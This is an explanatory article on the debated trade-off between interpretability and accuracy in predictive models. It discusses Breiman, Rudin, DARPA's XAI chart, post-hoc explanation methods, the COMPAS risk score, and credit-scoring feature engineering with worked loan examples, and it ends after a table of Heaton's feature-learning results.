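# The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in predictive models

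## Predictive models and the claim of a trade-off

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a case from facts already on record. Banks use these rules to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals how a patient will fare, and courts in the United States whether police will rearrest a defendant after release. A computer derives the rule from past cases. Some rules are short enough to fit on an index card and apply by hand, while others combine so many small calculations that nobody can follow them. Many researchers and practitioners believe that the rules nobody can follow predict better, so choosing a readable one means giving up some accuracy. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for some twenty-five years about this supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

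### From a table of loans to a prediction

Suppose a bank keeps a table of 10,000 past loans, with one row per loan. Most of the columns are *features*, which record what the bank knew when it made the loan: the borrower's income, age, existing debt and number of recent late payments. Another column, the *label*, records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the label well from the features, and the bank then applies the rule to new applicants, whose outcomes are not yet known.

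Testing the rule on the same 10,000 rows would overstate its accuracy, because a flexible enough rule could memorise every past loan and be useless on the next one. So analysts fit the rule on one part of the table, the *training data*, and measure its accuracy on rows they have held back, the *test data*. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gives two examples from his consulting work. A project on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds randomly split 30,000 compounds into a training set of 25,000 and a test set of 5,000. A project on forecasting ozone in Los Angeles used the first five years of records for training and the last two for testing, which is closer to how people use a forecast.

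The simplest measure on the test data is the *error*, the share of cases the model gets wrong. It can mislead when one outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody has an error of only 5% but is useless. Much of the literature therefore reports the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. For example, if two defaulters have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three borrowers who repaid have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The defaulter at 0.8 outranks all three who repaid and the one at 0.3 outranks two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the same risk for everybody, because a tie counts as half.

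### The models

*Logistic regression* is the oldest of the models that matter here. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If *p* is the probability of default, then

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the features and the b's the weights. The quantity on the left is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A weight of 0.7 on late payments means that each late payment multiplies the odds of default by about two, whoever the borrower is. Anyone can read that off the page. The price is rigidity, because each extra year of age has to move the log-odds by the same amount. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to exactly this: Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that she knows of no model in criminal justice or health care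 for which a straight line in age is appropriate.

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) removes that restriction. It keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In Rudin's example of a model of rearrest, the curve for age can fall through early adulthood and then level off. A reader can inspect the curves one at a time because the model only adds them up. For the same reason, a plain GAM cannot represent an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when a large debt is dangerous only at a low income.

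A *decision tree* handles interactions easily. It is a flow chart of yes–no questions (is income below 20,000? has the borrower missed a payment?) that ends in a prediction. Breiman tells how he grew a large tree to find out why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, then explained it to a group of judges. One branch showed longer delays in a particular district. As he left, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known those people were dragging their feet.

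A *random forest* consists of many trees, say 50 or 100. The algorithm grows each tree on a slightly altered version of the training data and limits the choice at each fork to a random handful of features, so that the trees differ. The prediction for a new applicant is the majority vote of the trees. *Gradient boosting* also uses many trees, but it grows small ones in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The same procedure can fit the curves of a GAM along with a few pairwise interactions. The result is an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), whose parts a person can still examine one by one.

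In a *neural network*, the features pass through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. "Deep learning" means using networks with many layers. These became the main method for image recognition and language years ago but long did poorly on tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient-boosted trees had dominated tabular data for two decades.

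Their own model, TabPFN, is a *tabular foundation model*. Hollmann and colleagues generated around 100 million artificial tables, each from its own random set of cause-and-effect relationships. They hid some of the labels in every table and trained one large neural network to fill them in. Unlike the models above, the network isn't fitted to the bank's loans. It takes in the old loans and the new applicants together and outputs the predictions in a single pass, without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 such models had replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. The latest version of TabPFN has 220 million parameters.

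Researchers call each of these models a *glass box* if a person can read and check its whole calculation, and a *black box* if a person cannot follow it. The standard glass boxes are logistic regression and small decision trees, and the standard black boxes are forests, boosted trees and neural networks, including foundation models.

### How the claim took shape

In his 2001 essay, Breiman criticised his own profession. He divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, in which he placed 98% of them, assumes a simple formula for how nature produced the data and estimates its weights. The second, to which he belonged, treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well on test data. He wanted the other statisticians to join the second culture. Part of his argument was that readable formulas predict badly. He wrote that in prediction, "accuracy and simplicity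 (interpretability) are in conflict", and called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simpler explanations.

Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can trace how a hundred trees produce their combined vote. He based the prediction grades on a comparison across ten data sets, and the forest had the lower test error on all of them. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

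Breiman compared forests with trees built by CART, a 1984 program he had helped create. Rudin replies that CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so a better tree of the same size may exist even when CART's is mediocre. She suspects that by "simple" Breiman meant only linear models and CART trees, not models like GAMs.

Fifteen years later, the research agency of the US Defense Department endorsed the idea. Its call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the accurate but obscure example and decision trees as the clear but less accurate one. The day after the call appeared on 10 August, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective bidders a chart with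 prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal one. The chart has fifteen labels, among them deep learning, random forests, Bayesian belief nets and decision trees, but it names no data set, gives no units and marks explainability as "notional". Gunning used it to state the goal of creating a set of new techniques that would be more explainable while keeping a high level of performance. When Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in a 2019 magazine article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, they openly called it a "notional graph" and wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension.

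Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that the chart's smooth slope from accurate to explainable is fiction, because no data generated it and neither axis has a defined meaning. She doubted that anyone could draw a fair version, since it is unclear which algorithms should go on it. Setting CART, from 1984, against a deep network from 2018 would compare two eras as much as two kinds of model. One can always produce a slope by deleting pieces of a complex model, but nobody works that way on a real problem. She also objected that the chart seems to assume a fixed data set. In practice, analysts look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data, fix them and fit the model again, and a readable model makes this easier. On her account, more interpretability can therefore lead to more accuracy. She called it a myth that a trade-off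 *necessarily* exists. She allowed that some applications might need a black box, though she had yet to meet one among high-stakes decisions.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a field still split between those who see accuracy and explainability as inversely related and those who think the two rarely conflict in practice.

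### Several claims in one

*SAFE ML* (Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest version of the claim. It proposes using a black box to make better features for an interpretable model, because each kind of model has drawbacks. According to the paper, black boxes may be highly accurate, but their opacity causes "lack of trust, lack of stability, sensitivity to concept drift". Interpretable models, it says, need more *feature engineering*, the work of making new columns out of the recorded ones (a ratio of debt to income, for instance), which takes a great deal of time.

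Gosiewska and colleagues measure models against four requirements:

1. High performance: the model is rarely wrong, or its average error is small.
2. Auditability: people can check it against criteria such as stability, fairness and sensitivity to drift.
3. Interpretability: its reasoning is open to the people it affects, who may be asking for a loan or a medical treatment, or facing a police search.
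4. Automaticity: a computer can produce it with little human labour.

They observe that people usually pick an automatically fitted black box, which offers performance and automaticity but sacrifices auditability and interpretability. The complaint about feature engineering fits the same scheme. On this view, a glass box can also perform well, but only if somebody engineers the features by hand, and then it is no longer automatic.

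Five separate claims are packed into this, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The accuracy claim is that black-box models predict better than interpretable ones. Researchers can settle this for a given dataset using test data, provided they specify which models they are comparing and which input variables each one receives.

The labour claim is that glass boxes need more feature engineering. The 2019 wording leaves unclear what the extra work achieves. A follow-up, *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020), states more exactly that an interpretable model needs this work to reach *satisfactory accuracy*. This version of the labour claim limits the accuracy claim, because the gap would exist on the raw columns and shrink as people improve them. The real choice would then be between accuracy, readability and working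 hours, and testing this requires counting hours as well as errors. The paper's abstract also describes the superiority of complex models over linear ones as a "common myth", so it does not treat the accuracy claim as a law.

The other three claims concern harm. The trust claim is that users place less confidence in a model they cannot follow. Only experiments or surveys with users can test this, and they don't show whether the confidence would be deserved. The stability claim concerns how much applicants' predictions change when the training data change a little, for example when the bank drops a few hundred loans at random and fits the model again. The drift claim is that opaque models suffer more than transparent ones from *concept drift*, a change in how the outcome depends on the features. For example, when interest rates rise, a level of debt that borrowers used to carry comfortably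 can begin to lead to default.

Gosiewska and colleagues make two different claims about stability and drift. In their abstract, they say that opacity causes models to be unstable and sensitive to drift. In their definition of auditability, they focus on whether people can check a model for these faults, and they argue that glass boxes come with a wider range of diagnostic methods. A bank's black box could hold up well through a recession even though the bank had no good way of knowing in advance that it would, and a scorecard could fail badly in the same recession even though every wrong weight was visible.

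## What makes a model opaque

The same model can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. The statistician who fitted a bank's logistic regression knows what every weight does. An applicant whom the bank turned down may never have heard of log-odds, and if the bank keeps the weights to itself, even a statistician outside the bank cannot follow the calculation. Opacity also depends on what the person wants to know. A model is opaque to a person, for a given question, if they cannot answer that question from the model's calculation with the access, training and time they have.

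### Secrecy, training and complexity

Some models are opaque only because their owners don't publish the calculation. Rudin counts proprietary models as black boxes even when they are simple. Owners have a commercial reason for secrecy, and defenders of secrecy add that people would game a published model. This worry is reasonable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which does nothing for their ability to repay. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, since raising one's credit score ought to require becoming a better risk. That is a good argument for fixing the score, but a lender with a flawed score and no replacement may still prefer to hide it.

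In other cases the calculation is public but the reader lacks the training to follow it. Clear presentation can help a lot. Rudin prints a scorecard with five yes–no items for the risk that police will arrest someone within three years of release. Four items, such as being 18 to 24 at release, add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. These risks come from a logistic regression in which the log-odds equal the score minus one, but a clerk can use the card without understanding logarithms.

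A complex model can remain opaque even when it is published and its readers know statistics. The debate over the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is mostly about this kind of opacity.

### Following the whole, the parts or the training

Lipton, a computer scientist, looked at what people mean when they call a model transparent and found three different things.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every step from the model's inputs and parameters to its prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton does not define "reasonable", but human capacity is limited enough to rule out many models. Rudin cites the old rule that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

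*Decomposability* means that every input, weight and step makes sense on its own, as with a split in a decision tree labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model built on obscure computed features is not decomposable, because its inputs aren't meaningful. Parts that are easy to read can still be misinterpreted. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

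*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single best solution, even on unseen data, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### How complexity builds up

Suppose the bank uses gradient boosting with 1,000 trees, each up to six questions deep. Each tree has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so the model has up to 64,000. To score one applicant, the computer follows one path through each tree and adds up the 1,000 numbers at the ends. A person could do the same by hand, and at five seconds a question, answering up to 6,000 questions would take at most a little over eight hours.

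Someone who read every tree would still understand very little about the model. The number at each leaf applies to a combination of up to six answers, so in every tree that includes debt, whether another $1,000 of debt matters depends on the other answers along the path. There are 38,760 ways to choose six of 20 features, and the trees can use thousands of these combinations.

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves to read. A single unit can still represent a specific pattern. If two features take only the values 0 and 1, a unit that adds them, subtracts one and outputs zero for any negative result will be active only when both are 1, say for low income together with high debt. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses units like this one to prove that a network can imitate any logical circuit. But training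 adjusts all the weights at once in whatever direction lowers the error. This usually spreads a pattern over many units and gives each unit a part in many patterns, so that looking up one weight reveals almost nothing.

With a tabular foundation model, the calculation for one applicant also uses 10,000 other people's loan records, though not all equally. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three such models on 49 data sets. In the version of TabPFN that Hollmann and colleagues described, one late layer puts most of its weight on a few training rows. A vote among the rows, weighted as in that layer, correlates at 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities and is five percentage points less accurate than the model. Forcing the layer to weight all rows equally reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49.

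A rival model, TabICLv2, is about as accurate but behaves quite differently, as if it compared the new row with the average of each class. Biloš and colleagues call these rules descriptions of behaviour rather than accounts of the internal computation. Even so, the rules make the models less opaque, at least to specialists, and they came from studying finished models rather than changing them.

### Asking a computer instead

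Even if nobody can follow a calculation, a computer may be able to answer people's questions about it. Barceló and colleagues used this idea to test the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. For each kind of model, they worked out how hard it is for a computer to answer several questions that a person might ask about a decision. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) did the same for forests and boosted trees in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*

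In the table, "easy" means there is a known method whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means nobody knows such a method and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question about a loan decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network | Forest or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts to change to reverse it? | easy | easy | hard | hard |
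| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| What is the shortest list of facts that settles it? | hard | easy | harder still | harder still |
| With these facts fixed, what share of possible applicants would the bank approve? | easy | hard | hard | hard |

The smallest change that flips a decision is easy to find in a linear model with yes–no features, because reversing one answer moves the total by the same amount whatever the other answers are. The computer ranks the features by how far each would move the total toward the opposite decision, then reverses them from the top until the decision flips. In a neural network, the effect of one answer depends on the others, so no such ranking exists. In the worst case the computer has to search through combinations of answers, and 50 yes–no features have about a quadrillion of those. Under some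 restrictions on the weights and an unproved but standard kind of assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

The table mostly agrees with the folk ranking, but trees and linear models each do better than the other on one question. The linear model's one "hard" rating is also less serious than it looks, because a computer can quickly and closely approximate the share of applicants, which isn't possible for networks in general.

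Bassan and colleagues trace the difficulty with tree ensembles to the number of trees. The questions stay hard even if every tree is small, but most of them become manageable if there are only a few trees, because a computer can then go through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, while the number for a thousand such trees has more than 1,800 digits. By this criterion, a bank that must use an ensemble is better off with a few deep trees than with many shallow ones. Keeping the ensemble small does not help in the same way with linear models, because the smallest-change question can be hard even for a weighted vote between two of them.

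All of these results concern how hard the questions are for a computer in the worst case. A computer may answer them quickly for a particular network, and even an answer it finds instantly may mean nothing to the applicant. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the definitive one.

### Three awkward models

A model can be hard to understand as a whole even when narrow questions about it are easy to answer. People routinely call logistic regression interpretable, but nobody could work through a model with 10,000 features in one sitting. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a sufficiently large linear model. Yet anyone can see what one feature does in the large regression by looking up its weight, and a computer can almost instantly find the smallest change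 to the input that would alter the prediction.

Whether a very deep tree is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. In a balanced tree with a million leaves, each decision takes only 20 questions, and an applicant can read that path in a minute. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank treats two districts alike may have to check all million leaves. The applicant's path can also mislead slightly, because the facts on it are enough to determine the decision but some may be unnecessary. The table shows that finding the shortest sufficient list of facts is hard even for a single tree.

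A boosted model of 1,000 one-split trees looks hopeless and turns out to be readable. Each tree asks one question about one feature and adds a number that depends on the answer. The order of addition doesn't matter, so one can gather all the trees that ask about the same feature:

h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀₀ = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here each h is the output of one tree, and f₁ is the sum of all the trees that split on the first feature. If one tree adds 0.4 for more than two late payments and another adds 0.2 for more than five, their sum is a step function that equals 0 for up to two late payments, 0.4 for three to five, and 0.6 for six or more. Adding up the trees for every feature in this way reduces the thousand trees to one curve per feature, so the model is a GAM. Explainable boosting machines are designed around this fact.

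A boosted model can no longer be drawn as one curve per feature once a tree splits on two features in succession. If the model adds 0.5 only when income is low *and* debt is high, that 0.5 belongs to neither feature's curve. It needs a two-way grid, and a path through six different features needs a six-way one. How opaque a boosted model is to a human reader therefore depends more on how many features each tree can combine than on the number of trees.

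Some questions remain hard to answer even when a model has one curve per feature. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that when each feature of a GAM has only a few possible values, such as income bands, a computer can quickly find the smallest change that would reverse a decision and the shortest list of facts that settles it. It is still hard to compute exactly what share of possible applicants the bank would approve. It is also hard to tell whether a given feature can ever affect a decision, because its curve may rise and fall without ever moving an applicant across the approval threshold.

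### Explaining a black box afterwards

Many people keep the black box rather than choose a simpler model, and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of its predictions that a separate method produces after training. Rudin thinks this is a mistake for high-stakes decisions, mainly because the explanation must be wrong about some cases if the black box is needed at all. An explanation that always matched the black box would be a readable model that could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

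Rudin argues that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model works, because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways. An explanation can also be accurate but give very little information. She shows a photograph of a dog with highlighting on the parts that a neural network used to label it a Siberian husky. The highlighting for the label "transverse flute" looks almost the same. It shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

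The argument works best against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "With $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan", can be exactly true, and the bank can verify it by running the model again. Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason. The smallest change may differ from person to person, since paying off $1,000 may be trivial for one applicant, while another would find it easier to change jobs.

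Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, put numbers on how much an explanation loses. If it really describes how a model uses its features, they argue, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They tried four popular methods:

- Partial dependence plots (PDP) show, for each value of a feature, the average prediction if every row had that value.
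- Accumulated local effects (ALE) build up a similar curve from small steps within narrow ranges of the feature.
- SHAP divides each prediction among the features.
- LIME fits a small linear model around each case.

Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added up the curves without fitting weights, and tested the sum on held-out rows. They used 13 real data sets and four kinds of black box: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. For comparison, they fitted a linear model and a GAM with smooth curves (a *spline* GAM) directly to the outcomes.

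| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Spline GAM | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are evidence against Rudin's view, but not conclusive. The GAM is less accurate than the black boxes, and the SHAP curves carry almost as much information about the outcome as the GAM does. A bank could therefore keep the more accurate model and lose little of the information a readable one would have provided.

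It is a fair reply to the claim that explanations are worthless, but it doesn't answer the fidelity argument. An applicant wants to know about the bank's prediction, and the explanations do less well at matching the black boxes' own predictions. The SHAP curves reproduce about 80% of the variation in those predictions, the PDP curves 70% and the LIME curves 54%. The missing part is systematic, because a sum of one-feature curves cannot express interactions between features. Selbæk and Hammer themselves attribute the black boxes' remaining lead to interactions, so the explanation leaves out what the bank gained by choosing a black box. The bank could have given up 0.017 of AUC and used the GAM, whose curves fully describe its predictions.

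Selbæk and Hammer also prove that when features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best summary that any set of one-feature curves could give. Real features are rarely independent, and they estimate the resulting loss at 1–2% for typical tables, but this figure comes from artificial data with mild correlations. On their real data, merely rescaling the PDP curves raised the share of variation the curves reproduce from 70% to about 80%. This suggests that the unscaled curves an analyst would look at can fall short of the best summary by more than 1–2%.

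The usual quality scores don't reliably detect bad explanations either. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, two established measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the intact version a better score only about a third of the time. Their own test detected the damage in nearly every case, but they acknowledge that it could give a good score to a useless explanation, such as one that scatters its information over forty features.

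### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it around a survey with more than 130 entries, rather than generating it with a standard machine-learning algorithm. Based on its documentation, Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it, which would mean that it is opaque because it is secret.

Outsiders who want to know how COMPAS works have to guess from its scores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to them, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that this confuses ProPublica's model with COMPAS itself, which doesn't appear to be linear. If COMPAS responds to age along a curve, a linear model will miss part of the effect and can attribute it to a feature correlated with age, such as race. COMPAS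 may therefore use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history already contain. Her objection concerns the inputs to the calculation and leaves open whether the scores disadvantage black defendants more, which anyone with the scores and the outcomes can measure. Outsiders could tell whether COMPAS uses race by looking at its formula, but the formula is not public.

Secrecy might be justified if it came with better predictions. Rudin compares COMPAS with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everybody else. On the Broward County data, the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. That is one county, but it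 is hard to see what the other 127 or so entries contributed there.

A judge can also see at a glance what the list leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to consider it themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

The length of the survey makes data-entry errors likely. If each of the 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of surveys would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Most of these errors may not change the result, but Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided bail outcomes. The rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so at the same error rate about 3% of cases would contain a mistake. A mistake in one of three entries is more likely to change the prediction, but the defendant can find it without asking the company for anything.

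## Why a transparent model needs features made for it

The three rules that match COMPAS in Broward County use age only in bands, which a person or program had to choose. Readable models can often be this short because their inputs already contain part of the pattern. Gosiewska and colleagues write that interpretable models need more of this work, called feature engineering. The arithmetic of logistic regression shows why a simple model depends on it.

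### What a weighted sum cannot represent

With two features, logistic regression sets the log-odds of default to b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Plenty of ordinary patterns don't fit this sum.

If the risk of default is flat up to two missed payments and jumps at the third, a straight line has to spread the jump over the whole range. It therefore predicts different risks for borrowers with no missed payments and those with two, who are equally safe. A yes–no column for "three or more missed payments" solves the problem, and its weight is the size of the jump. A straight line fits a U-shape, with high risk at both ends of a range, even less well because it can't both fall and rise.

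Interactions defeat even a model with curves. Suppose a bank lends in two currencies, and a loan is risky when the borrower earns in one and owes in the other. Let x₁ be 1 if the income is in foreign currency and x₂ be 1 if the loan is. The model gives these log-odds:

| | Home-currency loan | Foreign-currency loan |
|---|---|---|
| Home-currency income | b₀ | b₀ + b₂ |
| Foreign-currency income | b₀ + b₁ | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ |

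The scores on each diagonal, one holding the two safe cases and the other the two risky ones, add up to 2b₀ + b₁ + b₂, so no choice of weights can score both safe cases below both risky ones. Logicians call this pattern *exclusive-or*. A GAM fails in the same way, since a curve over a feature with two values is only a pair of numbers. Adding one column, "the currencies differ", lets either model separate the safe cases from the risky ones.

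Ratios cause a similar problem. An extra $10,000 of debt raises the ratio of debt to income by 0.5 for someone who earns $20,000 and by 0.05 for someone who earns $200,000, but a logistic regression on debt and income must treat the two increases alike. Adding the ratio as a column fixes this. Using the logarithms of debt and income sometimes works too, because log(debt/income) equals log(debt) − log(income), a weighted sum. Logarithms don't help if the risk jumps once debt passes 40% of income, because the position of the jump depends on both numbers.

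Finally, some features are categories with dozens of levels, such as occupation. Numbering 40 occupations from 1 to 40 would impose a meaningless order. The usual coding gives every level but one its own yes–no column, so the model has 39 weights to estimate, some of them from a handful of loans. Analysts therefore merge levels. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, shows a program reducing ten loan purposes in a German data set to five groups. Used cars form their own group, with a default rate of 13%, while domestic appliances and education are grouped together at 45.5%. The program keeps business and new cars (34.8%) apart from furniture and "others" (34.3%), probably because it merges only neighbours in an alphabetical list.

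Such features can greatly improve a transparent model's accuracy. In an artificial data set that Gosiewska and colleagues built from a step function and a forty-level category, plain logistic regression classified 73.6% of cases correctly. With numeric values split into suitable bands and the category's levels grouped, it reached 97.6%.

GAMs and explainable boosting machines need less feature engineering because they can find thresholds and U-shapes in the raw columns. Analysts mainly have to build such features by hand for logistic regression and the scorecards that lenders derive from it.

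### Ten thousand loans

Suppose the bank sorts its 10,000 past loans by the borrower's age. Young and old borrowers default more often than those in between.

| Age | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Straight-line prediction | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 5.3% | −0.55 |
| 30 to 59 | 6,000 | 180 | 3% | 4.8% | 0.49 |
| 60 and over | 2,000 | 140 | 7% | 4.3% | −0.40 |

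The straight-line predictions come from a logistic regression on age that, for simplicity, treats everyone in a group as 25, 45 or 65 years old. Default rates fall and then rise with age, which a straight line can't match, and the best fit is almost flat. It predicts the lowest default rate for the oldest borrowers, although they default more than twice as often as the middle group. Its AUC is 0.52, barely better than guessing, and an analyst who saw only this result might conclude that age is useless for predicting default.

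Now replace age with two yes–no columns, one for "under 30" and one for "60 or over". The fitted model is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = −3.476 + 1.034 × (under 30) + 0.889 × (60 or over)

For a borrower under 30, the log-odds are −2.442, a probability of 8%. The probabilities for the other groups are exactly 3% and 7%, because the model has three parameters to match three rates. The AUC rises to 0.62. The algorithm and data are unchanged, and the new model is, if anything, easier to read.

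Credit scorecards usually go a step further and replace each band with a number called its *weight of evidence*. Lenders call repaid loans "goods" and defaults "bads", and the definition is

weight of evidence = ln( share of all goods in the band / share of all bads in the band )

The bank has 9,520 goods and 480 bads. Borrowers under 30 account for 1,840 of the goods, or 19.3%, and 160 of the bads, or 33.3%. Their weight of evidence is ln(0.193/0.333), about −0.55. The same calculation gives ln(0.611/0.375) = 0.49 for the middle band and ln(0.195/0.292) = −0.40 for the oldest. A negative number means that the band has a larger share of the bads than of the goods. Some authors, including Szepannek, invert the fraction, which reverses every sign.

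The logarithm makes these numbers fit logistic regression perfectly. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, point out that a band's weight of evidence equals its own log-odds of repayment minus the log-odds for all borrowers. For the under-30s that is 2.442 − 2.987 = −0.545. So a logistic regression can reproduce all three default rates from a single column:

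log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = −2.987 − (weight of evidence for age)

A full scorecard does the same for every feature and adds up the results. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses, writes its logistic regression in this form, with one weight per converted feature. When features overlap, as age and years in the current job do, their weights move away from −1 so that the model doesn't count the same evidence twice.

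Using one column per feature leaves fewer weights to estimate than using one per band. Szepannek therefore recommends weights of evidence for small data sets and suggests that using the bands directly may predict better when there is plenty of data. Either way, each band needs enough defaults. Sudjianto and Burakov's formula gives the variance of a weight of evidence as 1/goods + 1/bads, counted within the band. The standard error is 0.08 for the under-30s, but it would be about 1 for a band with 19 goods and one bad, too large for the band's value to be of much use. Even in this large table, the difference between the youngest and oldest borrowers is only 0.14, with a standard error of 0.12, so we can't tell which of the two groups is riskier, although both are riskier than the middle one.

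Age bands can make a borrower's estimated risk drop from 8% to 3% on their thirtieth birthday and then stay the same for thirty years. Szepannek reports that banding loses fairly little information. A more serious limitation is that banding one feature at a time doesn't capture interactions between features, and he notes that finding those typically takes a lot of business experience.

### How black boxes make their own features

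A decision tree would find the age bands without help. The standard algorithm tries every possible cut and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest. On the loan table it would cut at 30 first, giving groups with default rates of 8% and 4%, and then cut the older group at 60, giving rates of 3% and 7%. Forests and boosted models repeat this search hundreds of times on many features.

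The search can still miss an interaction that a tree could represent. If the currency example has equal numbers of loans in all four cells, with default rates of 2% where the currencies match and 10% where they differ, borrowers with home-currency incomes default at 6% overall, and so do those with foreign-currency incomes. Splitting on either feature alone doesn't improve the predictions, so an algorithm that looks only one step ahead has no basis for choosing either one for its first split. Real data are rarely this balanced, and the features in most interactions have some predictive value on their own.

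A neural network builds new columns as it trains. Two units are enough for the currencies. One computes x₁ − x₂, the other computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero when its result is negative. Their sum is 1 when the currencies differ and 0 otherwise, which is the column an analyst would have made by hand. The last layer then takes a weighted sum of the units. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes its network as a function that produces a hidden representation and a linear model that predicts from it. A classification network is thus a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers made. It is opaque because those features seldom correspond to anything as clear as "the currencies differ".

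### What black boxes find hard

In *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, Heaton (2017) tested how well models construct features on their own. He generated ten artificial data sets in which the outcome was calculated from the inputs by a fixed formula, and trained four kinds of model on each: a neural network, a random forest, gradient boosting and a support vector machine, which predicts from a case's similarity to selected training cases. He counted a mean squared error above 0.05 as a failure.

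| Formula | Neural network | Support vector machine | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, square, square root or polynomial of one input | learned | learned | learned | learned |
| Difference of two inputs | learned | learned | learned | learned |
| Ratio of two inputs | failed | failed | learned | learned |
| Count of "yes" answers among 50 inputs | learned | learned | failed | failed |
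| Distance between the roots of a quadratic equation | learned | failed | learned | learned |
| Ratio of two differences | failed | failed | failed | failed |

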